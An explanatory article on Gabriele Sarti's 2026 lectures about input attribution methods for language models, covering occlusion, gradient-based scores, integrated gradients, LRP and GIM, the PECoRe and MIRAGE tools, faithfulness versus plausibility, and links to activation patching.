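# Gabriele Sarti on plausibility, faithfulness and the limits of attribution methods

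## Who is Gabriele Sarti, and what do attribution methods compute?

Input attribution is a family of techniques for explaining one prediction of a neural network. They score each part of the input, such as a word in a sentence or a pixel in a picture, by how much it mattered to the output. Many of the techniques began with image classifiers in the 2010s. Researchers also apply them to language models, the systems behind chatbots and machine translation, to find out which sentence of a document led a model to give a particular figure in its answer, or which word led a translation system to write "he" where the original has no gender.

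Gabriele Sarti works on attribution methods for models that generate text and, with colleagues, wrote Inseq, an open-source Python library for attribution. His dissertation, *From Insights to Impact* (Sarti, 2025), aimed to make translation systems more transparent and more useful to professional translators. The University of Groningen awarded him a doctorate for it in December 2025, and it won the European Association for Machine Translation's 2025 Best Thesis Award from among four candidates (EAMT, 2026). He joined Northeastern University in Boston as a postdoctoral researcher in 2026, according to his Khoury College staff profile, *Gabriele Sarti*. He works there in David Bau's laboratory on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing project with US government funding for studying why AI models make the predictions they do. On 24 February 2026, he gave Bau's students a guest lecture,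 *Attribution, Tracing Influence to Inputs and Model Components*, in which he went through the main methods and said what he thinks is wrong with each.

### A definition with a gap in it

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer then adds updates to these lists, and how the list at the last position yields one number for every token in the vocabulary. An operation called softmax turns those numbers into probabilities that sum to one. The model uses these probabilities to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

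In his lecture, Sarti defined an attribution method as a map from an input with *d* parts to *d* scores, α₁ to α_d, where αᵢ is the relevance of part *i* to the prediction. He told the students that "relevance" is "left vague on purpose" because it is very hard to formalise what it means for something to be important to a prediction.

Any list of *d* numbers fits the definition, so when two methods disagree, the definition doesn't determine which is right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to address this by tying the scores to a stated set of changes to the input. Scores count as faithful only if they predict the effect of those changes within a stated tolerance, and only if the changes resemble the model's training data.

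Attribution methods would add little to a simple linear model. If a price estimate is 3 times the floor area plus 2 times the number of rooms, the coefficients already show what each input does. A deep network chains many nonlinear steps and has no such coefficients, so researchers either change the input and observe the output, or approximate the network with a linear function.

### Occlusion

Sarti's running example is the prompt "Welcome back, ladies and", which a model continues with "gentlemen". Occlusion takes out one token, runs the model again and records the fall in probability:

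αᵢ = P(gentlemen | full prompt) − P(gentlemen | prompt with token *i* replaced)

In an invented example, the full prompt gives "gentlemen" a probability of 0.90, and removing "ladies" lowers it to 0.10, so "ladies" scores 0.80. Removing "back" instead lowers it to 0.88, so "back" scores 0.02. A token's score is negative if removing it raises the probability.

Bau interrupted to ask what replaces the missing word. "There is no good answer to that, actually," Sarti replied. Models such as BERT are trained on sentences with some words masked, so a mask is normal input for them. GPT-type models only predict from left to right and have no mask token. If the replacement is unrealistic, the probability may fall because the sentence is strange and not because "ladies" is missing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raised the same concern about images with altered pixels in *Axiomatic Attribution for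 Deep Networks*. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) still lists broken coherence among the faults of perturbation methods for text.

One remedy is to try many random replacements and average the results. Sarti's figure was 100 replacements per token. At that rate, explaining one predicted word takes 500 runs of the model for a five-token prompt and 100,000 for a thousand-token prompt.

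### Gradients, and the sign that goes missing

Gradients take much less computation. During training, a gradient measures how a small change in each of the network's weights would change its error. For attribution, the weights stay fixed, and the gradient measures the rate at which the probability of "gentlemen" would change with each number in the prompt's embeddings. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute all of these rates.

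The result is a list of numbers for each token, as long as the embedding, but a reader wants one number per word. Suppose, again with invented values and a two-dimensional embedding, that the gradient for "ladies" is (3, −4). The L2 norm, or vector length, is the usual choice and gives 5. Adding the absolute values gives 7, and a plain sum gives −1. One of the students, Courtney Maynard, had asked whether attribution can show that a document pushes a model away from the right answer. Sarti said that it can, but only if the aggregation keeps the signs. The L2 norm makes every score positive, so a reader can't tell whether a word counted for or against the prediction. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) had already called aggregation a "fundamental but often overlooked step" in *Inseq*.

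Multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives another answer, which estimates the word's contribution rather than the output's sensitivity to it. If the embedding of "ladies" is (2, 1), gradient times input is 3 × 2 + (−4) × 1 = 2. Sarti's reason for the extra step is that a gradient can be very large simply because the number it applies to is very small.

Both have a more basic defect, which is that they can give a score of zero to an input that affected the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero, and so is the score of x, the only input. Something similar can happen when a model is almost certain of "gentlemen" and small changes to the prompt no longer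 affect the probability.

### Integrated gradients and their axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues solved this by collecting gradients along a path. Choose a baseline x′ that stands for "no input", draw a straight line from it to the real input x, and add up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

In the example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property known as completeness.

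In practice a computer approximates the integral in steps, which takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per prediction according to the 2017 paper. Sarti also objects to the baseline. For images, a black image reasonably represents the absence of anything to see. For text, the 2017 paper proposes an embedding of all zeros, which in his view has no meaning in language. Researchers have also tried mask tokens and tokens for unknown words. He thinks sampling baselines at random is the best idea, but averaging over many of them multiplies the already large number of gradient calculations. A variant that bends the path through the embeddings of real words "kind of works", he said, but isn't much better. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, left integrated gradients out of their comparison because someone explaining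 a real prediction has no correct answer to check against, and so can't tell which baseline or how many steps to use.

The case for integrated gradients always rested more on axioms than on tests. One axiom, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with the same output for every input also get the same attributions. Sarti thinks the axioms "don't really matter". He argued that two networks that rely on different cues will give different outputs for some input, so the situation the axiom covers hardly arises. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that the axioms single out integrated gradients, and they supply new sets of axioms that do so within a certain class of methods.

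### His first choice: better rules for the backward pass

Sarti told the class that "there's no established norms" for attribution and that every new paper does it differently. When Bau pressed him for advice, Sarti said he would start with methods that keep the single backward pass but change its rules, and he named two such methods.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output score backward through the network, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. In a linear layer, each input receives a share proportional to its contribution. If two inputs contributed 6 and 4 to a sum with a relevance of 5, they receive 3 and 2. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply quantities together in their attention layers, where each position in the text gathers information from the others. AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP, splits the relevance of a product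 equally between its factors. Arras and colleagues prove that the whole procedure is equivalent to gradient times input with modified gradients, which supports Sarti's point that it takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

The second method is GIM, short for Gradient Interaction Modifications. (The machine transcript of the lecture has "dream method", but Sarti's description fits GIM.) *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem caused by softmax. If a model attends to two positions with weights of 0.5 each, and both carry the same information, removing one makes softmax move its weight to the other, so the output does not change. Each position then looks irrelevant, although together they determine the output. Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks towards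 zero in the same situation. To prevent this, they recompute softmax with a flatter distribution during the backward pass. They also hold the network's rescaling factors constant and halve the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied, since an ordinary gradient counts that input twice.

Edin and colleagues tested these methods on seven models and six datasets. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is how far the model's prediction falls when the top-scoring tokens are removed. On yes-or-no questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient times input scored 0.39 and integrated gradients 0.40, against 0.61 for AttnLRP and 0.60 for GIM. The gap is similar in most of the other pairings of model and dataset. Integrated gradients scored close to zero on five of the six datasets with one small Qwen model, though they narrowly beat GIM on three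 datasets with the smallest Gemma model. These results are good support for Sarti's first choice, but weaker support for the softmax idea that drew him to GIM. When Edin and colleagues switched off the softmax correction, scores often barely moved and sometimes rose. When they switched off the halving rule, which GIM shares with AttnLRP, scores usually fell sharply, in one case from 0.59 to 0.09.

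*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes LRP using the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. AttnLRP splits credit equally at each multiplication, so it gives the three numbers 6, 6 and 12 when they are grouped as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 when they are grouped as 2 × (3 × 4). Implementation invariance forbids this change in credit because the function is the same. Sarti's reply about different cues does not cover this case, which involves no different cues. However, standard attention has a softmax between its multiplications, which prevents a simple regrouping, and You and colleagues say only that the axiom may be broken there too.

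In their experiments with BERT, an older form of LRP, which passes no relevance through the attention weights, agreed better with occlusion than AttnLRP did. But the older form does worse on tests that insert or delete many tokens. And if Edin and colleagues are right about redundant positions, occluding one token at a time is a poor way to judge attribution methods.

### His second choice: forward passes only

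When a text is too long or a model too big to compute gradients, Sarti would use methods that need no backward pass. Early methods of this kind treated attention weights as measures of importance, which he called misleading because a large weight may multiply a tiny vector and so contribute almost nothing. Later methods measure how close each weighted vector is to the sum of them all.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, build on that measure of closeness. They start from the prediction, work down through the network, and keep only the connections whose share of the total exceeds a threshold. On one standard task this took 5 seconds, while a search that altered the model's internal states one by one took 8 minutes.

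The speed is real, but the method did poorly in later tests of accuracy. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on the same Llama model in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They measured how much probability the right answer keeps when only the top-scoring tokens remain, and subtracted how much it keeps when those tokens are removed. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Factual completion | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
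|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weights | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Information flow routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Information flow routes did worse than random scores on two of the three datasets, and the plain attention weights that Sarti warned against beat integrated gradients on all three. These results call for some caution because Jantsch and colleagues developed the winning method themselves, and they remove tokens by setting their embeddings to zero, a vector Sarti considers meaningless. Ferrando and Voita also designed their routes more to trace paths inside the network than to rank input words. Still, the routes averaged only 0.40 in the tests by Edin and colleagues, against 0.27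 for chance and 2.13 for GIM. Sarti's second choice looks hard to defend on anything but speed. The winning method in the table also modifies the backward pass, which fits his first choice well, although the table includes neither LRP nor GIM.

### From one word to a whole text

So far the prediction has been a single word, but a generated answer has many, and each becomes part of the input for the next. Inseq therefore repeats the attribution at every step. It produces a table with one column per generated token and one row per token that came before it, and can add each token's probability underneath. In Sarti's demonstration, a model completes "To innovate, one should" with "think outside the box". At the start of the idiom, "innovate" has the highest score. A few words in, the scores shift to the idiom's earlier words, and the token probability rises from about 50% towards 100%.

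The 2023 release offered gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, attention weights and several other methods, but neither LRP nor GIM. Sarti and colleagues used it to study a model that must translate a genderless Turkish pronoun as "he" or "she". The model chose "she" for only 5 of 49 occupations. With plain gradients, the occupation word's score rose with the occupation's gender imbalance in US labour statistics (a correlation of 0.25), but this pattern did not appear with integrated gradients, where the correlation was 0.09 and not statistically significant.

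A student asked whether gradients would work on a long chain of reasoning. Sarti answered that hardly any token gets a score of exactly zero, not even function words that make no difference, and that in a long context the importance tends to spread thinly over all the tokens. He thinks the relative sizes of the scores are still informative, and suggested that future models with sparser internal operations might give cleaner scores.

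The other difficulty is the amount of computation. For a 200-token answer, integrated gradients with 50 steps need 10,000 gradient calculations, while LRP or GIM need 200. PECoRe, which Sarti developed with colleagues, reduces the number by first identifying the generated words that depend on the context and then attributing only those.

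## Does an explanation that makes sense to people describe what the model did?

PECoRe is short for Plausibility Evaluation of Context Reliance. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that her income was too low, and she might believe it, even though the bank's model rejected her because of her postcode.

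In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish more clearly between criteria such as plausibility and faithfulness. They also proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because labeling explanations simply faithful or unfaithful may set a standard no method can meet.

In his February lecture, Sarti described faithfulness as centred on the model and plausibility as centred on the user. He said an explanation with one doesn't necessarily have the other. Some researchers, he added, see a trade-off between them, because simplifying an explanation further for users hides more of the model's complexity.

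A student asked how much explanation is enough. She said that if someone asked why she ate an egg that morning, she could answer that she was hungry, or she could start with her mother feeding her as a baby. Sarti answered that an explanation is sufficient when it predicts behaviour well enough for its intended use. He added that in medicine he probably wouldn't trust even a very faithful explanation, because the stakes are so high.

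His test is practical because behaviour is easier to check than an inner process, but it is weaker than the definition of faithfulness. An explanation can identify the wrong cue and still predict a model's answers for one hospital's patients, then fail to predict them at another hospital.

### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers have no record of a model's true reasons, so they usually test faithfulness by changing the input. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two standard measures in *ERASER* (2020). Comprehensiveness, which Edin and colleagues used in the tests described earlier, removes the top-scoring tokens. Sufficiency keeps only those tokens. If R stands for the top-scoring tokens:

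comprehensiveness = P(output | full prompt) − P(output | prompt without R)

sufficiency = P(output | full prompt) − P(output | R alone)

Faithful scores should give high comprehensiveness and sufficiency close to zero. Suppose "gentlemen" has a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.05 if we remove "ladies and" but only to 0.85 if we keep "ladies and" and remove everything else. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

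Like occlusion, both measures can make a prompt unnatural. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens with sentences from film reviews. They counted an altered sentence as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than it gave 99% of the originals. For a small Gemma model that follows instructions, deleting the top-scoring tokens made between 20% and 81% of the sentences unnatural, depending on the attribution method. For a version fine-tuned on the reviews, fewer than 3% became unnatural.

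Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead have a second language model rewrite the top-scoring tokens, up to half the sentence, until the first model changes its answer. The fewer tokens this takes, the more faithful the scores. With the fine-tuned model, this took about a third of the tokens for scores based on the vector length of the gradient and about 45% for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did no better than random scores, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, and the original integrated gradients paper recommends at least 20. On news articles, no method clearly beat random scores.

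Other researchers have tried to soften the deletions with two measures, Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which blank out tokens at random with probabilities that depend on their scores. In Soft-NS, the soft version of sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.9 stays nine times out of ten. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found that a method can do better on this measure by giving everything high scores, because more words are kept and the output changes less. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while plain gradients kept 21. As expected, random scores did better on Soft-NS, by 0.132 to 0.087.

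The paper's correction rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. After this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency with both models in the study, but on comprehensiveness they still beat plain gradients with one model and raw attention weights with the other. A method's faithfulness score therefore depends heavily on the test used.

### Measuring plausibility

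The usual test of plausibility compares attribution scores with human labels. For "A report about the Impressionists has", an annotator would mark "report" as the reason for "has", because the verb must agree with it. But the model might rely on "A", which also signals a singular noun. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023), which introduced PECoRe, uses this example to show that comparison with human labels can make reasonable behaviour seem implausible.

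A poor match with the labels can also have two different causes, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which one applies. In a second talk, on 27 March 2026, Sarti used the sentence "After she finished working, the pretty manager went home because she was tired." People link the second "she" to the first, but an attribution method might point to "pretty". If the method is faithful, it has exposed a stereotype in the model, which got the right word for the wrong reason. But the method may be unfaithful, in which case the model may have chosen the word for the right reason.

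Sarti likes another test, counterfactual simulation, in which a person looks at the scores, predicts what the model will do if some word changes, and then runs the model to check. He treats this as a test of plausibility, but it also tests faithfulness, since a convincing explanation that leads to wrong predictions will fail. Earlier studies used it mostly with classifiers, and he thinks it is harder with generated text.

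### Why this word and not another?

An attribution can look wrong because the reader has a different question in mind. In the lecture, Sarti showed gradient scores for the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the model continues with "barking". The word "from" had the highest score, while "dog" had the least effect of any word. Bau called this "very counterintuitive".

Sarti defended the scores. Without "from", the next word would not need to end in "-ing", so "from" is essential to "barking". People overlook this because they silently compare "barking" with another verb that would fit, such as "eating", and only "dog" makes "barking" more likely than "eating".

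Contrastive attribution, which Yin and Neubig proposed in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), uses the gradient of P(barking) − P(crying) instead of the gradient of P(barking). Since "from" supports both verbs, its influence largely cancels out, and "dog" gets a high score. According to Sarti, Yin and Neubig found that such explanations made people better at predicting whether a changed word would change the output.

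Both sets of scores can be faithful, because they explain different things. The contrast makes an explanation more plausible without simplifying the model, but the scores depend on which alternative is chosen. If someone compared "barking" with "bark", "from" should matter again. Sarti calls himself "a big fan" of using contrast for language, where a model chooses among many possible words, and he has combined it with LRP.

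### How PECoRe works

Contrastive attribution still requires someone to choose which word to explain and what to compare it with. PECoRe takes both from the model. In March, Sarti gave the example of translating "I moved the table. It was very heavy." into French. The French word for table is feminine, so the second sentence should be "Elle était très lourde." A model given only "It was very heavy" lacks the information to choose the right gender and may well begin with the masculine "Il".

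The model first translates the second sentence with the first one as context. PECoRe then runs the model again without the context, but forces it to produce the same translation word by word, recording the probabilities at every step. Forcing the same translation keeps the two runs comparable. If the second run could begin with "Il", later differences might come from that word and not from the missing context.

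At each step PECoRe compares the two probability distributions by their KL divergence, which sums over every word *w* in the vocabulary:

KL = Σ P_with(w) × log [P_with(w) / P_without(w)]

Suppose the model gives "elle" a probability of 0.90, "il" 0.05 and everything else 0.05 with the context, and 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 without it. If we treat "everything else" as one word, the divergence is about 1.80. At "était" the context makes hardly any difference, so the divergence is close to zero. In the main tests, a token counted as context-sensitive if its score was at least one standard deviation above the sentence's average.

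For each context-sensitive token, PECoRe finds what the model would have written at that point without the context, which here is "il". It then scores every context word using the gradient of the difference between the probabilities of "elle" and "il". If the model works as it should, "table" scores highly, and PECoRe reports the pair "table" and "elle".

One of Bau's students asked whether forcing undermines the method, since the model might never write that translation without the context. Sarti conceded that this can produce "potentially out-of-distribution behavior", meaning that the model may face inputs unlike its training data. He was not very worried, because the forced run serves mainly to pick out tokens. He even likes that PECoRe should not flag the feminine "lourde", which the model can infer from "Elle" without any context. In his view this reflects how the model really operates.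 Still, "lourde" depends on "table" through "Elle", and a reader who wants to know everything that depends on the context would miss that link.

### PECoRe against human labels

Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe on English-to-French translation, using 250 examples from film subtitles with ambiguous pronouns and 400 handwritten examples, some with pronouns and some with words such as "bow", which can mean a weapon or a ribbon. They fine-tuned three translation models to use up to four preceding sentences. The larger of two OpusMT models then got the right pronoun in 83% of the subtitle examples, up from 16%, but it needed the context to do so in only 58%. Many of the other correct answers matched a default, such as choosing the masculine.

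When used to identify context-sensitive tokens, KL divergence agreed with the human labels at least as well as measures based only on the probability of the chosen word. Contrastive gradients were the most robust choice for tracing these tokens back to the context, though the results varied widely between examples. The attention head that best matched the labels lost the most accuracy when PECoRe identified the context-sensitive tokens itself.

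Some of PECoRe's apparent errors came from gaps in the labels. It flagged "vous" and "toi", the formal and informal words for "you", where the translation had to match the tone of earlier sentences. The annotators had marked only words that depend on gender, so these correct detections counted as mistakes.

Sarti and colleagues measured plausibility because they wanted to know whether translation models use context as people do, and human labels are a natural standard for that. They avoid the word "faithfulness" because researchers use it in conflicting ways. But they can answer their question about the model only if the gradients correctly identify the cues it uses, and agreement with human labels doesn't establish that.

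PECoRe's most interesting findings came from unlabelled Wikipedia text. One model translated the sports score "26-00" as "26:00", and PECoRe linked the colon to a kick-off time of "10:00" in the previous sentence. Another referred to a king and "Madam Elizabeth" with the feminine "elles", which PECoRe traced to a "mob of market women". No annotator would mark a kick-off time as the reason for a score, but if PECoRe is right, that implausible explanation is the true one.

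### From context to citations

MIRAGE applies the same procedure to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) treat these documents as the context. MIRAGE finds the answer tokens that depend on them, traces each one to the highest-scoring document tokens, and cites the documents containing those tokens. Each sentence in the answer gets the citations of all its tokens.

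Qi and colleagues first compared MIRAGE with human judgements of whether a document supported a short answer, using 1,144 examples in five languages. MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 83.4% of the time when it used the top 5% of document tokens, and 86.7% of the time with a threshold tuned on 142 labelled examples. An 11-billion-parameter model that classifies whether one text implies another reached 84.2% with machine translation into English and 68.0% without it.

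Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with self-citation, where the prompt asks the model to add citations to its own answer, on longer answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They removed the citations from each answer and used MIRAGE to add new ones. Precision is the share of citations that are correct, recall is the share of the needed support that the citations cover, and F1 combines the two.

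| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, self-citation | 41.4 | 24.3 | 30.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, MIRAGE (top 5%) | 44.7 | 46.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, self-citation | 37.9 | 19.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, MIRAGE (top 5%) | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.6 |

MIRAGE had a clear lead with Zephyr. With Llama 2, it found more of the support but made many more wrong citations, so its overall lead was small. Much of its advantage in recall probably comes from citations that the models left out. Zephyr cited nothing for 54.5% of its sentences, and Llama 2 cited nothing for 62.4%.

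When an audience member asked in March what these citations were judged against, Sarti said human labels. That is true of the short answers, but the 11-billion-parameter model judged the citations for the Reddit questions. Sarti also acknowledged a "potential gap" between what influenced the model's answer, which MIRAGE is meant to show, and what people think should have influenced it. An automatic judge doesn't narrow this gap, because it checks only whether the documents support the answer, not how the model produced it.

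In one example from the paper, Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms, and cited Document 3. That document describes using the code to stop an alarm that has already gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as correct because Document 3 does not support the claim. But Zephyr may well have taken the idea of the keypad from Document 3 and misread it. In that case Document 3 did influence the answer, and a faithful citation would include it. Removing the document and running the model again would help show whether it did, but neither of the two evaluations included such a test. Sarti therefore goes further than the evidence when he credits MIRAGE with "ensuring faithfulness" in his 2026 summary of his dissertation.

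He is more critical of the method's details. MIRAGE used plain gradients, which he described in March as "pretty bad" for long contexts. He would now use AttnLRP or GIM.

### Could models explain themselves?

In his February lecture, Sarti took up a student's objection that looking inside a model may be unnecessary if it can cite its sources. He replied that models have only recently become good at citing. Before that, systems typically compared the answer with each document and cited the most similar one. He can imagine models that understand their own workings well enough to make methods like his unnecessary, but thinks today's models are "still kind of far" from that.

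In March he added a case in which similarity would fail. If a hidden trigger in a document makes a model mention a certain word, the document and the answer may not resemble each other. A similarity score then wouldn't show the connection, but attribution could. He and his colleagues haven't tested this.

His reply is reasonable because a model that writes "[3]" is predicting one more token, and Document 3 may support an answer that the model could have produced from its training alone. Qi and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which models explained their answers in ways that were plausible but generally did not match the models' internal processes. Better citations would not by themselves solve this problem, because a cited document can support an answer without being the reason the model gave it.

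The experimental case against self-citation is much weaker, and it is now dated. Qi and colleagues tested two small models from 2023 that had no special training in citing sources, and left out models that did, such as Command R, which already existed. Missing citations and wrong formats are failures to follow instructions, and Sarti now describes models as fairly precise at citing. Self-citation also works with commercial chatbots, whereas MIRAGE needs access to a model's weights. The 2024 results give little reason to expect MIRAGE to beat a current model at finding documents that support an answer. It could still be better at finding the documents the model actually used, but testing that would take a different experiment.

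## What does an attribution score prove, and how does it serve mechanistic interpretability?

An attribution score doesn't prove that a word caused an answer. To test that, researchers would have to change the documents and run the model again. Sarti told Bau's students that attribution is valuable for generating hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by other means.

One reason is that a score applies to a single prompt. Sarti told a student that the method works on one example at a time, and that one example "doesn't tell you much" about the model in general. To make a general claim, researchers have to repeat the attribution over a dataset, as he and his colleagues did with 49 occupations in their study of gender bias. Bau saw the focus on a single example as an advantage, since people often want to know about one particular answer.

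A high score also doesn't mean the answer would change if the word were missing. Another student asked what happens when two documents have the same content. Sarti said language models tend to rely on the last mention, so the last mention would probably score highest. If someone deleted it, the model could use the earlier mention and give the same answer. Occlusion has the opposite fault. It would give both mentions low scores, as it does with the redundant positions that GIM was designed to handle.

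Most methods also score each word separately, though words often work together, as in "not bad". Second-order methods such as integrated Hessians measure how a change in one word alters the effect of another. For example, the second derivative with respect to both inputs is 1 if the output is x × y, where the inputs interact, and 0 if the output is x + y, where they don't. But a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, and far more groups of three or four. Sarti thinks such methods are practical only if researchers decide in advance which words belong together, such as the words of one phrase.

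### Does 3 + 3 equal 7?

Sarti gives an example of a hypothesis about Flan-T5, a small Google model. When asked "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?", the model answered yes. Bau expected the digits to matter most, but integrated gradients gave them little weight and the function words around them more. Sarti suspected that the model had recognised a yes-or-no question and then guessed. He asked whether 3 + 3 equals 7, and the model answered yes again.

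The second answer shows that the model doesn't reliably check the sum, but not whether it guesses, always says yes, or tries to add and fails. The scores were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Sarti had attributed the probability of "yes" relative to every other word in the vocabulary, and the words that mark a yes-or-no question would affect that probability even in a model that added perfectly. The same problem arose with "from" and "barking", and his remedy applies here too. Attributing the difference between "yes" and "no" would show much better whether the digits affect the choice.

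A tester could also have found the fault without any scores by trying a few wrong sums. Some critics make this objection to attribution in general, arguing that a method which only shows what a model used in one input may be no more informative than testing the model on a good set of examples.

This objection has less force when nobody would think of the right test. In March, Sarti gave the model Zephyr a text about a made-up church in Groningen and asked how old the church was. The model answered 143 years. PECoRe linked the number to the text, but also to "few words" in an instruction to answer briefly. Sarti said he could have guessed the first link but not the second. Removing the instruction would be an easy way to test the second link. However, he didn't say in either talk how many such surprising links hold up when someone changes the linked words.

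### Where to start looking inside the model

Attribution can also show where to start studying a model's internal workings. In another demonstration, Sarti gave a small language model three retrieved documents and asked when the most successful player in NBA history was born. The model gave a nonsensical date and called the player "Steven John". PECoRe flagged "John" as dependent on the documents and traced it to "Steve" and "John" in the third one. Without the documents, the model would have continued with what Sarti took to be Stephen Curry's surname. He concluded that the document had steered the model away from a reasonable answer.

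That conclusion is stronger than the method supports. In the run without documents, PECoRe forces the model to repeat the words before "John", including "Steven". The model therefore only had to complete a name, and might never have generated "Steven" by itself.

The example still gives a researcher a good place to start, with one output word and two words in one document. The next step in mechanistic interpretability would be to find which components carried the name from the document to the answer. The standard tool for this is activation patching, which Neel Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* (2023) with a pair of prompts for the model GPT-2 Small. The first is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which should continue with "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the bag, so the answer should be "John".

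The researcher runs the first prompt and stores the model's internal states. She then runs the second prompt, replacing the model's state at one layer and one position with the stored one. If the answer changes to "Mary", that state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information travels. In GPT-2 Small, it stays at the second mention of the giver's name in the early layers and moves to the last word of the prompt around layers 7 and 8.

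A circuit is a set of components that work together to perform a task like this one. Finding one takes many patches and carefully matched prompts, and Ferrando and colleagues add that someone who knows the task still has to decide which components belong to the circuit. Sarti says that patching every position in three long documents would be "much more painful" than starting from the few words that attribution picked out.

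Patching intervenes in the model, so it can show causes, which a gradient alone can't. But redundancy complicates patching too, because if two components both carry the name, disabling one may leave the output unchanged. Nanda also describes components that do little until an earlier one is damaged, and then take over its function.

### Is saliency obsolete?

In March, Sarti said that many interpretability researchers now call saliency maps a "dead direction" but still use saliency to find circuits.

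Attribution patching is the clearest example. It uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a patch without carrying it out:

estimated effect = (state in first run − state in second run) × gradient in second run

Suppose one number in the model's state is 5 in the first run and 2 in the second, and the gradient is 0.4. The estimate is (5 − 2) × 0.4 = 1.2. For a state made of many numbers, the estimate is the sum of these products. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every patch. Nanda calculates that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, and that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

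Attribution patching is gradient times input with two changes. It uses an internal state instead of a word's embedding, and a second prompt as the baseline. Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to the connections between components, so Sarti is right that it is "saliency, effectively". Ferrando and colleagues report that a version with integrated gradients finds more faithful circuits.

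Gradients can help a researcher decide which of 120,000 patches to run, but that doesn't make a saliency map, a coloured map of input words, a good explanation. Nanda recommends taking the components with the highest scores, then checking them with real patches.

### Finding a fact with one backward pass

Sarti and colleagues had a similar idea at about the same time. In the paper that introduced Inseq, they tried to locate factual knowledge inside GPT-2, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Earlier researchers had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that disturbs the input with random noise and then restores one internal state at a time. This takes a separate run for each position in each layer, or 480 runs for a ten-token prompt and a 48-layer model. Sarti and colleagues instead took the gradient of the difference between the right answer and a wrong one, which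 let them score all the internal states at once with one forward and one backward pass.

Causal tracing had found an important site in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". According to Sarti, the Inseq scores also showed this site, but they were "much coarser" and put far more weight on the last token of the prompt.

A likely reason is that the experiment contrasted two answers but not two prompts. Attribution patching subtracts the states in one run from those in another, so any state that is the same in both gets a score of zero. Inseq had no second run to subtract. The model always makes its prediction from the last position, so the output is sensitive to that position whatever the subject is. Sarti noted that attribution patching "got a lot more traction" than his version.

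### Better rules, smaller circuits

Evidence from inside the model also supports Sarti's preference for better backward rules over integrated gradients. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with a rule called RelP on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Like AttnLRP, RelP needs one backward pass and halves the gradient at multiplications. It also treats several other operations as constants.

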